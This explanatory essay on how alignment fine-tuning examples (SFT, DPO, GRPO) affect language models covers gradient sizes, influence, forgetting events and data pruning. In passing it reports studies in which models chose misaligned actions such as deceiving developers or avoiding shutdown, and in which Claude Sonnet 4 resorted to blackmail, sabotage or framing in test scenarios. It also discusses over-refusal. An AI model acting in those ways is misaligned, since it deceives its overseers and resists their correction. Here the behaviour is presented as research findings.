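# Which alignment fine-tuning examples change a model, and which are already learned

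## What does it mean for a training example to change nothing?

Alignment fine-tuning is the training a developer gives a language model after its main training to make it helpful, honest and safe. The developer collects requests with good answers, or pairs of answers with the better one marked, and adjusts the model so that its answers become more like the good ones. These collections are large. The open recipe reused in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) has 2.15 million conversations in its first stage, about 150,000 of them on safety, and 270,000 pairs of answers in its second, 26,000 of them on safety. Some of those examples probably teach a model nothing, but to find out which ones, we first have to define what it means for an example to teach nothing.

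### How a model learns from examples

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and has it predict each token from the ones before. The loss measures how bad each prediction was. It is close to zero when the model gave the true next token a probability near one, and it grows as that probability falls. After each batch of text, the training software takes a gradient step. It works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have lowered the loss, then adjusts all the parameters at once by small amounts in those directions.

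Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but has no consistent way of answering questions. If a user asks it how to descale a kettle, it may give instructions, or it may continue with five more household questions, since the web also contains lists of questions. Fine-tuning then trains the base model with additional gradient steps on far less data. Developers combine three kinds of fine-tuning, which *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, defines briefly.

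Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a given answer to a given prompt. In an invented safety example, the prompt asks what to put in a piece of meat so that the neighbour's dog stops barking for good. The answer declines to help poison the dog, then suggests keeping a log of the noise and talking to the neighbour or the council. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it usually counts only the answer's tokens.

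A preference pair has one prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on putting all their savings into a brother's restaurant. The chosen answer points out that the money could be gone within a year and asks what the user would live on. The rejected answer calls the plan a wonderful show of family loyalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, as the baseline. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) contrasts this kind of training, which compares whole answers, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which works token by token. Lambert also notes that the chosen answer doesn't have to be correct, only better than the rejected one.

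In reinforcement learning, an example consists of a prompt and a way of scoring answers, with no answer supplied. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to the prompt, scores them, and makes those that beat the group's average more probable and the others less probable. The clearest case of an example that changes nothing is when the model writes eight answers to the dog question and all eight get full marks. None beats the average, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update in that step. SFT and DPO are less clear-cut because their loss rarely reaches exactly zero. Nearly every example therefore moves the parameters a little, and one has to ask whether that movement has any observable effect.

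### Three meanings of "already learned"

Someone who calls an example "already learned" may have any of three different facts in mind.

A model may already get an example right before training on it, and pretraining alone can cause this. Tice and colleagues built four models of 6.9 billion parameters each, varying only what the pretraining text contained about AI. They gave the models scenario questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding a shutdown. A model pretrained on ordinary web text picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. A model whose text included about 1% of synthetic documents about AIs behaving well picked it 9% of the time. On questions that no synthetic document had covered, the rates were 40% and 6%. A fine-tuning example about accepting a shutdown would teach something new to the model pretrained on ordinary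 text, but the other model would mostly have learned it already. The example alone doesn't show whether it is already learned in this sense, because that depends on the model.

The model may also get an example right soon after training starts because of what it learned from other examples. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured this for preference pairs. They tracked the implicit reward margin, which is how much more the model in training favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does, scaled by a constant. A pair's learned step is the training step after which this margin stays above a threshold, 0.4 in their runs. They computed it only on pairs kept out of training, so the model could learn these pairs only from other examples. For 300 such pairs, across four models and ten training subsets per model, the learned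 steps ran from 1 to 948, and the order in which the models learned the pairs stayed much the same from run to run. The models seem to learn some pairs after very little training. However, the threshold is a convention, and a pair above it could still change the model further if it were in the training set.

Or removing the example may leave the finished model's behaviour as it was. The direct check is to train once on the whole dataset, train again without the example, and compare. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, write the effect of removing a set of examples S from a dataset D in this way:

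effect of removing S = f(model trained on D without S) − f(model trained on D)

Here f is whatever quantity the experimenter cares about. For safety, it could be the unsafe rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully. An example or set of examples that has no effect on f is redundant.

Training with and without an example never gives exactly the same model, because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that even a second run on identical data will generally give a different model. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, therefore define influence through a statistical test that compares many training runs with the example to many without it. By this test, an example changes nothing if the two sets of results differ no more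 than they would by chance. A single run can be badly misleading. Panda and colleagues swapped the order of just two pictures of the digit 1 in the training of a small image classifier, and existing methods rated one of the pictures as highly influential when it came early and much less so when it came later.

Averages over many runs can also mislead, because they can hide differences between runs. Panda and colleagues imagine one example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 points and another whose removal raises it by a full point in one run out of ten, so that both have the same average effect. In a toy regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. This matters for safety because a developer releases one trained model, not an average of many.

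An example that a model already gets right at the start of fine-tuning may still matter, because it may preserve that behaviour while the rest of the training pushes the model in another direction. Checking whether the model gets an example right is much easier than retraining without it, but using early success to infer redundancy can give the wrong answer. Tice and colleagues found that their best-behaved base model became slightly more misaligned after fine-tuning, which they attribute to using safety data aimed at misuse and toxicity when their test was about deception and power-seeking. Examples about deception would have looked superfluous for that model at the start, but they might have prevented the change. The reverse error is also possible, since a model may never get a mislabelled pair right and removing that pair may still make no difference.

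### One refusal among a thousand, and one of a kind

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 near-identical refusals of requests to poison a pet. Removing any one of them changes nothing, because the model learns the same behavior from the other 999. But removing all 1,000 could still change the model.

Suppose the model helps with 60% of such requests before training, and each refusal in the dataset cuts the remaining rate by a twentieth. One refusal takes the rate from 60% to 57%, a hundred take it below 0.4%, and a thousand take it to practically zero. Removing any one of the thousand has no visible effect, removing 900 still leaves the rate below 0.4%, and removing all of them returns it to 60%. Adding up the effects of the thousand single removals therefore predicts a change of about zero, when removing them all changes the rate by 60 points. Adding up the effect each refusal would have as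 the only one in the dataset predicts a change of 3,000 points, which is impossible.

Both errors turn up in research on influence. Heo and colleagues warn that two near-duplicates can each look highly influential, yet adding both does about as much as adding one. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes the opposite, groups whose total effect is much larger than the sum of their members' effects. Both can be right, because adding examples to a dataset that lacks a lesson is different from removing them from one that has plenty. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues removed coherent groups of up to a quarter of the training data from simple linear classifiers. Estimates built from single examples ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but were mostly smaller than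 the true effects. The paper also shows that accurate ranking isn't guaranteed in general, so for language models the underestimation is a reasonable concern, but the ranking may not be reliable.

Similar examples do not always duplicate each other. Heo and colleagues prove that, for classifiers, two similar inputs overlap in effect if they have the same label, but have more effect together than separately if their labels differ, because the pair shows where the boundary between the labels is. This applies to safety data only by analogy, because a model that writes answers is not a classifier. A comparable pair would be a refusal to help poison a dog and a full answer about which human foods are poisonous to dogs.

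Suppose only one example in the dataset shows an AI agent admitting that it deleted a customer's files by mistake. Removing that example could take away the model's only lesson on admitting such mistakes. It could also make no difference, either because the model has learned enough honesty from other examples or because one example among two million was too few to have an effect. An ordinary safety test would probably not reveal which, because if none of its prompts involves a concealed mistake, the unsafe rate stays the same either way. A finding that an example is redundant therefore holds only for the behaviours the test measured.

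### Why it matters

Training examples that change nothing can waste money. Lambert puts a human preference label at about $1 to over $10, against less than a cent for a label from an AI model. A small delivery contract is about $500,000, and Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of this data probably never reaches a final model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes building models that score answers, gives a lower price of $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. It also reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a seed set brought almost no gain, though the pairs may not have been redundant in the strict sense, since bad labels could have cancelled out good ones. The cost argument is much weaker when AI models do the labelling.

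Over-refusal, the habit of declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, is a better reason. Lambert's example is a question about how to kill a process on a Linux computer. Once a thousand refusals have brought the unsafe rate to zero, a second thousand cannot lower it, but they may still teach the model to refuse harmless requests that contain words like "poison". The second thousand would then seem redundant if only the unsafe rate were measured, even though they made needless refusals more common.

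The number of training examples is also not a measure of how much a model learned from them. If a developer reports 150,000 safety examples but most of them repeat one another, that figure is a poor guide to how the model will act in situations the examples don't cover.

### Fitting an example and acquiring a disposition

A model fits an example when it gives the answer a high probability, or when it favours the chosen answer in a pair over the rejected one. A disposition is a tendency that shows across many situations, including ones unlike the training data. Developers train on examples to produce dispositions, but this doesn't always work.

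*Every Sample Counts* (2026) reports a case where fitting the training examples better barely changed the loss on test examples. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a safety dataset in different ways, had different training losses but almost identical test losses.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turns down very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. Using transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered it to about 3%. But training so close to the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits.

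The same examples can also leave different models with different dispositions. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models identical SFT and DPO. Afterwards, with a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining data included text about well-behaved AIs.

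Fit and disposition are related, however. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) argues that training shapes behaviour fairly reliably on familiar kinds of input, and that the surprises come on unfamiliar ones. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found considerable regularity even on unfamiliar inputs when it studied emergent misalignment, which is broad bad conduct that appears after training on narrow bad examples. In models fine-tuned on medical questions, the rate of unsafe answers to such questions tracked the rate on DIY questions, and one line fitted models of different families and sizes (on a probit scale, which stretches out rates near 0% and 100%). Experiments on unsafe answers cannot show whether good conduct spreads in the same way. If it does, a developer could estimate some of a model's behaviour on unfamiliar questions from its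 behaviour on familiar ones. But each line applies to only one pair of domains, so the developer would have to measure a new line for every new domain before relying on it.

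## How strongly does one example push the model?

Each example in a batch contributes a push to the gradient step. The loss function determines the size of that push, so it can be derived for each of the three kinds of fine-tuning. In all three, the push shrinks as the model gets the example right, though what counts as right differs between them.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Before a language model gives probabilities, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. If the target token (the one that comes next in the training answer) has probability p, the loss on it is −log p. Differentiating the loss gives a simple rule, which Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write in vector form:

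push on the target token's score = 1 − p

push on any other token's score = −(that token's own probability)

A target token with a probability of 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, and one with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of 0.01. The training software multiplies these pushes by the learning rate, a small constant.

Very surprising tokens differ much more in loss than in how strongly they push the model. As a token's probability falls from 0.05 to 0.0001, its loss triples from 3.0 to 9.2, but its push (one minus the probability) grows only from 0.95 to 0.9999.

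Most tokens in an answer are easy to predict. Suppose the refusal to help poison the neighbour's dog is 60 tokens long. Five tokens, mostly near the start, decide whether the model refuses, and each has a probability of 0.2. The other 55 each have a probability of 0.99. The average loss is then 0.14, the same as if every token had a probability of 0.87, so the example looks nearly learned. But simply adding up the pushes gives a total of 4.55, of which 4.0 comes from the five deciding tokens.

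### Preference pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO with this loss for a prompt x, a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(c|x) / π_ref(c|x)] − β log [π(r|x) / π_ref(r|x)] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under the reference model, and β is a constant. The expression inside the outer brackets is the implicit reward margin, m. The logistic function σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) maps it to a number between 0 and 1. Differentiating the loss shows that each example pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with both pushes multiplied by β and by a weight of σ(−m). The weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate.

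Before the first training step, the model being trained and the reference model are normally identical. Both ratios in the loss are then 1, so every pair starts with a margin of 0, a weight of 0.5 and a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Because the starting loss is the same for every pair, it can't rank them from easy to hard. A developer who wants that ranking has to train for a while first, as Gao and colleagues did to find learned steps. Pairs still differ in how hard they push the model at the start. If the two answers are nearly identical, the effects of raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other mostly cancel out.

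The margin measures improvement over the reference model, not whether the model ranks the two answers correctly. Even if the model is already a million times as likely to write the sober answer as the flattering one in the pair about putting all one's savings into a brother's restaurant, that pair still starts with a weight of 0.5, the same as a pair whose answers the model ranks the wrong way round. So if pretraining has already taught the model what a pair is meant to teach, DPO does not reduce that pair's weight.

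The weight also falls slowly. At a margin of 0.4, Gao and colleagues' threshold for a learned pair, the weight is still 0.40, four fifths of its starting value. If β is 0.1, reaching a margin of 4 means multiplying the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by e^40, or about 10^17. A gain of 22% at each of 200 tokens is enough to produce that change.

### Prompts with scored attempts

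In GRPO, the push on each of the G answers in a group depends on that answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a good refusal earns 1 and a harmful answer earns 0. If seven of eight answers refuse, each refusal has an advantage of 0.38 and the harmful answer has one of −2.65. If all eight refuse or all eight are harmful, every advantage is zero and the reward produces no gradient. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so the software either sets the advantage to zero or adds a tiny constant to the denominator.)

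Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, give the probability of such a zero-variance group when each attempt succeeds with probability p:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts, this is under 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.99. They also show that the average gradient from a prompt can't exceed a constant times √(p(1−p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.1 at p = 0.99. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) proves a similar limit from the spread of rewards within one group. These are upper limits, so a prompt with mixed results may still change the model only slightly. But choosing prompts with mixed results seems to work in practice. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small network to predict which maths problems would give the most mixed results, and used those problems for training. On a collection of over three million problems,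 five models reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 28% to 64% fewer steps.

A model that refuses 99% of the time learns nothing from the reward in most groups, because they contain only refusals. In the few groups that include a harmful answer, that answer usually gets a large negative advantage. A prompt the model almost always handles correctly is therefore still useful for correcting rare failures, but only if the developer can sample enough answers to find one.

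An example can produce a gradient even when its reward doesn't, because many versions of GRPO add a penalty, the KL term, for drifting away from the reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect of this penalty in RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers). A model with 1.5 billion parameters attempted each problem in a maths dataset 512 times, and it always solved or never solved 190 of them. When the researchers trained only on those 190, the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the updates. Such prompts mainly hold the model near its starting point, which could matter if other examples are moving it away.

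A zero-variance prompt may also contain information that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't capture. In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave a bonus to correct solutions that differed from earlier ones. This bonus alone raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 47.1% to 51.1%, but it applied to every prompt, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the all-correct groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists other remedies, such as drawing new samples, skipping prompts likely to be uninformative, or using the model's uncertainty about each token as a substitute signal.

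### Can eight attempts show that a prompt is learned?

Some prompts give a reward signal but the model hardly improves on them. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) looked at maths problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model found at least one correct solution during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. Between 17% and 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable in three small models. Neither supplying more correct attempts nor removing the KL term helped. The gradients from unlearnable problems had little in common with those from other problems, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the model represents the unlearnable problems badly.

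Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the experiment with one of the models and found that the label "unlearnable" was too strong. The model improved on those problems at about a third of the rate for the learnable ones. The set of "unlearnable" problems was also unstable. Across five training runs, it contained 74 problems under the published rule for combining the runs and 228 under an alternative rule. Testing one unchanged model twice reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between runs, so most of it came from sampling too few attempts. With eight attempts per problem, the predicted overlap between two such sets (the problems in both, as a share of the problems in either) was 0.63. An overlap of 0.90 would take about 242 attempts per problem.

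The gradient comparison had a similar flaw. Hard problems produce few correct solutions to average over, so their gradients are noisier. Gradients from easy problems were 2.3 times as similar to one another as gradients from "unlearnable" problems, but only 1.5 times as similar when Chakma and colleagues used equal numbers of correct solutions. That second comparison included only 28 of the 71 "unlearnable" problems, so the size of the real difference is still uncertain.

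The same arithmetic applies when deciding whether a prompt is already learned. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten has a 43% chance of passing eight attempts in a row. A developer who drops every prompt with a perfect score on eight attempts will therefore drop some that the model still fails fairly often. It's less clear that this ruins training. Chakma and colleagues compared two filters, one of which removed over five times as much usable signal as the other. The resulting models differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point, but the experiment was too small to resolve differences of that size.

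### How a step on one example changes another answer

So far the push has been on the example itself. What a developer usually cares about is how training on one example changes the model's answers to other prompts. Ren and Sutherland split this change into three factors. If the model takes one step on prompt u with its training answer, the change in the log-probability of an answer y to another prompt o is approximately:

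Δ log π(y|o) ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u)

Here η is the learning rate, and A, K and G are matrices or vectors. Ren (2025) gives the factors plainer names in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*.

G is the prediction gap, the model's probabilities on the training example minus the target. In supervised fine-tuning, G is the push described above with its sign reversed, and in DPO it includes the weight σ(−m).

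K is the similarity between the two prompts, including the answers so far. It measures how much the parameters that affect the scores on one also affect the scores on the other. This similarity can differ from a reader's judgment. Ren and Sutherland found that answers written by ChatGPT all counted as very similar to one another, whatever their content.

The factor A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. It accounts for normalisation: probabilities have to sum to one, so raising one token's score lowers the probabilities of all the others. A depends only on the model's current probabilities for the prompt being observed.

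Because the gap and the similarity multiply, an example can have little effect on a behaviour because either one is small. If each is simplified to a single number, a near-copy of a test prompt with a similarity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.01 gives 0.009. A loosely related example with a similarity of 0.1 and a gap of 0.95 gives 0.095, about ten times as much. So the examples that most resemble a safety test aren't necessarily the ones that change its result.

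Ren and Sutherland first demonstrated this on handwritten digits. Training on a picture of a 4 raised the probability of "4" for other 4s, but also for 9s, since the two look alike. They then fine-tuned language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference examples and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answers. During supervised fine-tuning, rephrasings of the training answer became more probable at first, then less probable as the prediction gap shrank and normalisation became the stronger effect. Answers to other training questions kept becoming more probable, even in response to the wrong question. They suggest that this is one source of hallucination, where a model answers one question with facts it learned for another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to refusals that spread to harmless prompts.

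The formula describes a single small training step. To reason about a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative similarities between examples stay fairly stable. Their experiments support this assumption, but it may not hold for every model.

### The squeezing effect

DPO pushes down the rejected answer, and this can have odd results when the model would hardly ever have written it. Suppose a rejected answer to the savings question begins "Honestly, your plan is", and the model's probabilities for the next word are those in the "Before" column below. The rejected answer continues with "idiotic". Pushing a word down reverses the supervised rule: its own score falls by 1 − p, and every other word's score rises by that word's own probability. "Great" therefore gains 0.9 and "risky" only 0.06. With a learning rate of 1, which is unrealistically large but makes the effect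 easy to see, one step gives these results:

| Next word | Before | After pushing down "idiotic" | After pushing down "great" |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 90% | 95.5% | 88.6% |
| risky | 6% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| unusual | 3.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| idiotic | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

The developer wanted to discourage rudeness, but the model became more flattering. "Risky", probably the best word here, lost more than half of its probability, although the training pair did not penalize it. Lowering the probability of "great" instead spreads the lost probability over the alternatives.

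Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a simple classifier, they prove that the label being pushed down always loses probability and that the most probable of the other labels always gains. If one label already dominates, the rest tend to lose probability too, and the effect is stronger when the rejected label was already improbable. The table leaves out the upward push on the chosen answer, which would cancel the effect if both answers had the same words up to this point, but not once they have diverged.

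The effect also occurs in language models. During DPO, the answers Ren and Sutherland tracked became less probable, including the chosen ones. Meanwhile, the total log-probability of the model's own top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. The log-probability of the chosen answers rose more slowly in supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90. The model's top choices don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland think the effect may explain why some models start repeating phrases after DPO.

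An example that the model already gets right can still do harm. DPO starts every pair at the same weight, even if the model would almost never write the rejected answer. The weight falls as the margin between the two answers grows, though perhaps not fast enough. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that moderately easy rejected answers keep enough weight to destabilise training. They reduced the push on rejected answers to which the model already gave a low probability. In a 72-billion-parameter image-and-text model, this raised accuracy on a broad test of image questions to 74.6%, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO.

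Ren and Sutherland first ran supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one trained only on chosen answers, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. This fits the explanation, though the test used only one model, with 1.8 billion parameters, and the size of the gain depended on the judge. Another option is to take rejected answers from the model's own output, since the model likely gives those a high probability.

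### Gradient size and usefulness

Each of these pushes is measured at one moment in training. By the end of training, each of the thousand refusals to poison a pet has a tiny gradient, because training on them has taught the model to refuse. A developer who measured gradients only on the finished model and deleted every example with a small gradient would delete all thousand and lose the behaviour in the next training run. Measuring before training avoids that mistake but still misses examples that are needed only to preserve a behaviour.

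A large push may also move the model in a bad direction. In one experiment in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, researchers trained a model on a single hard geometry problem. The checking program rewarded attempts that stated the correct answer, 40, with no reasoning. Over 58 steps, the model's average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on a standard maths test fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Training repeatedly on one problem is an extreme case, but wrong labels can cause similar trouble in ordinary preference data. If someone has marked the worse answer as chosen and the rest of the data teaches the model to prefer the better one, the pair's margin becomes negative. At a margin of −4, the pair's weight is 0.98, nearly twice its starting value, so some of the strongest pushes late in training may come from labelling mistakes.

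## What do forgetting events reveal about which examples can be removed?

A developer can track an example through the whole training run, rather than measuring its effect at one moment, and count its forgetting events, the times the model gets it wrong after having got it right. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) introduced this measure for image classifiers in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*. They could remove between 30% and 80% of the training images without losing accuracy, starting with those that had the fewest forgetting events. Similar savings would be useful for alignment data, but the method relies on conditions that language-model fine-tuning rarely meets.

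### How to count forgetting events

A neural network that learns a second task often loses its ability at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Toneva and colleagues asked whether the same thing happens within a single task. Each batch is in effect a small task, so the gradient step on one could undo what the network learned from an earlier one.

Checking every example after every gradient step would be too slow, so their software checks an example only when it appears in a batch. It stores whether the previous prediction for that example was right, and adds one to the example's count of forgetting events whenever a right prediction is followed by a wrong one. The count is a lower bound because the software misses cases where the network forgets an image and relearns it before the next check.

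Suppose a network sees three photos six times each, and "right" means that it predicts the label in the dataset:

| Photo | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane in a clear sky | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | 0 |
| Plane on a green field | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | 2 |
| Horse labelled "plane" | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0, ranked as infinite |

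The plane in a clear sky is an unforgettable example because the network learns it and never gets it wrong afterwards. The horse has no forgetting events either, but only because the network never learns it. Toneva and colleagues rank examples like the horse as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often, a convention that *Data Pruning* (2026) also describes.

### Which images were unforgettable

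Toneva and colleagues found that the share of images that were unforgettable in all five of their training runs was 91.7% for MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), 75.3% for a harder version of MNIST with the pixels of every image scrambled in the same way, and 31.3% for CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photos in ten classes). On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and a tenth as many images per class, 7.6% were unforgettable. A larger share of images seems to be unforgettable when the images in a dataset are more alike.

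The counts reflected more than noise. They had an average correlation of 89.2% between two runs with different random seeds. As a control, the researchers shuffled each gradient before applying it to a copy of the network, so that the copy's weights changed about as much as the original's but in meaningless directions. The copy forgot each image at most twice. The images with the most forgetting events also tended to be misclassified by the widest margins, so the events were not mostly narrow misses.

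A developer has to train a network before knowing which examples to remove, so the ranking saves little training if it works for only that network. Rankings transferred fairly well between networks. Training a smaller network identified many of the images that were unforgettable for ResNet18. A third network, which took four times as long to train as ResNet18, still came close to its best performance when trained without the 30% of images that ResNet18 had forgotten least. The ranking also stabilized after 75 of the 200 passes through the data, and 25 passes gave a reasonable approximation.

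### Removing images

Toneva and colleagues tested whether unforgettable images were needed by deleting images in order, fewest forgetting events first, and retraining from scratch on the rest. On CIFAR-10, they could delete 30% of the images with no real loss of accuracy and 35% with a loss of less than 0.2%. The limit was about 50% for scrambled MNIST and 80% for ordinary MNIST. Deleting images at random lowered accuracy quickly.

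Networks apparently still need some of the unforgettable images. At the 80% limit, 12,000 MNIST images were left, of which only about 5,000 were forgettable and the other 7,000 or so were unforgettable. For scrambled MNIST, about 15,000 of the 30,000 remaining images were unforgettable. Only CIFAR-10 reached its limit at roughly the point where no unforgettable images were left. An unforgettable image can be removed as long as enough similar ones stay, just as one of the thousand refusals to poison a pet can be.

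Toneva and colleagues explain the results by analogy with the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. Only the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, determine its position, so all the others could be deleted without moving it. Earlier theoretical work had shown that gradient descent finds the same kind of boundary in linear networks when the classes are separable. In this analogy, forgettable images are the support vectors of a deep network.

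In an experiment that supports the analogy, researchers trained a network alternately on 5,000 unforgettable CIFAR-10 images and 5,000 forgettable ones. The network stayed accurate on the unforgettable images while it trained on the forgettable ones, but its accuracy on the forgettable images dropped sharply when it trained on the unforgettable ones. In safety data, the support vectors might be borderline requests, such as the question about foods that are poisonous to dogs.

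### Telling informative examples from wrong ones

In CIFAR-10, images that were forgotten more often were more valuable for training, up to a point. Toneva and colleagues removed 5,000 images at a time, and accuracy fell more when the removed group had a higher average number of forgetting events. The drop shrank again for the most forgotten groups, which suggests that some of those images were harming training.

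Many of the most forgotten examples probably had wrong labels. When the researchers randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the most forgotten images were ones with changed labels, and none of the changed images were unforgettable. In CIFAR-100, all 36 of the most forgotten images appeared in the dataset more than once under different labels, such as a photo labelled both "girl" and "baby", so the network could not get both copies right. A frequently forgotten example may therefore be unusual and worth keeping, or mislabelled and worth removing.

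Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, tried to separate the two cases by recording probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. After each pass through the data, they noted the probability p that the model gave to the labelled answer, and computed two numbers for each example:

confidence = average of p over all passes

variability = standard deviation of p over all passes

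Suppose the probabilities for the plane on a green field are 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7. Its confidence is 0.5 and its variability 0.31. If the probability for the mislabelled horse alternates between 0.05 and 0.1, its confidence is 0.075 and its variability 0.025. Both photos rank high by forgetting events, but they differ widely in confidence and variability. Swayamdipta and colleagues call examples like the plane ambiguous and examples like the horse hard to learn. Most examples in their datasets were easy to learn, with high confidence and low variability.

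They tested this on RoBERTa-large, a language model used as a classifier, with WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences in which the model has to choose the noun that fills a gap. They trained on different thirds of the data and measured accuracy on WinoGrande itself and on WSC, a similar test from another source:

| Training data | WinoGrande | WSC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7% | 86.0% |
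| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Third chosen by forgetting events | 75.5% | 84.8% |
| Hardest-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Choosing training examples by forgetting events worked better than random choice on one test and slightly worse on the other. Training on the most ambiguous third of examples came close to full-dataset performance on WinoGrande and exceeded it on WSC. The hardest third did nearly as well, even though wrong labels should be concentrated there. WinoGrande probably has too few wrong labels for that to matter, since a simple detector based on confidence flagged only 31 of its examples. When two of the researchers relabelled a sample by hand, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones.

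The easy examples were still useful, however. When the researchers kept only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande or less, the model performed at chance, although it did learn from random subsets of the same size. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones made training work again.

Language models write a growing share of training data, and the map may look different for examples they write. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) compared maps of human-written data with maps of data written by the model Gemma 27B. The maps were similar for judging sentiment and tagging parts of speech, but on a task with several labels per text, Gemma produced no hard-to-learn examples.

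Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, found a different way to identify wrong labels. They trained a network on one half of a dataset until it got every example in that half right, then trained it only on the other half and recorded when it forgot each example from the first. The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly, because correctly labelled examples in the second half contradicted them, and forgot rare examples slowly, because little in the second half was related to them.

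With 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed, ranking by this forgetting time rated a mislabelled image as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one 94% of the time. Ranking by ordinary forgetting counts did so 58% of the time, barely better than guessing. Maini and colleagues suspect that networks learn mislabelled images so late that there is little time left to forget them. Toneva and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, possibly because they trained for at least twice as long.

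The method also worked on language. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The first sentences it forgot in the second half of training were all mislabelled, including "Lacks depth", which the dataset marked as positive. The result depends on the learning rate, because a network forgets nothing if the rate is very low and everything if it is very high.

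### Does the method carry over to alignment fine-tuning?

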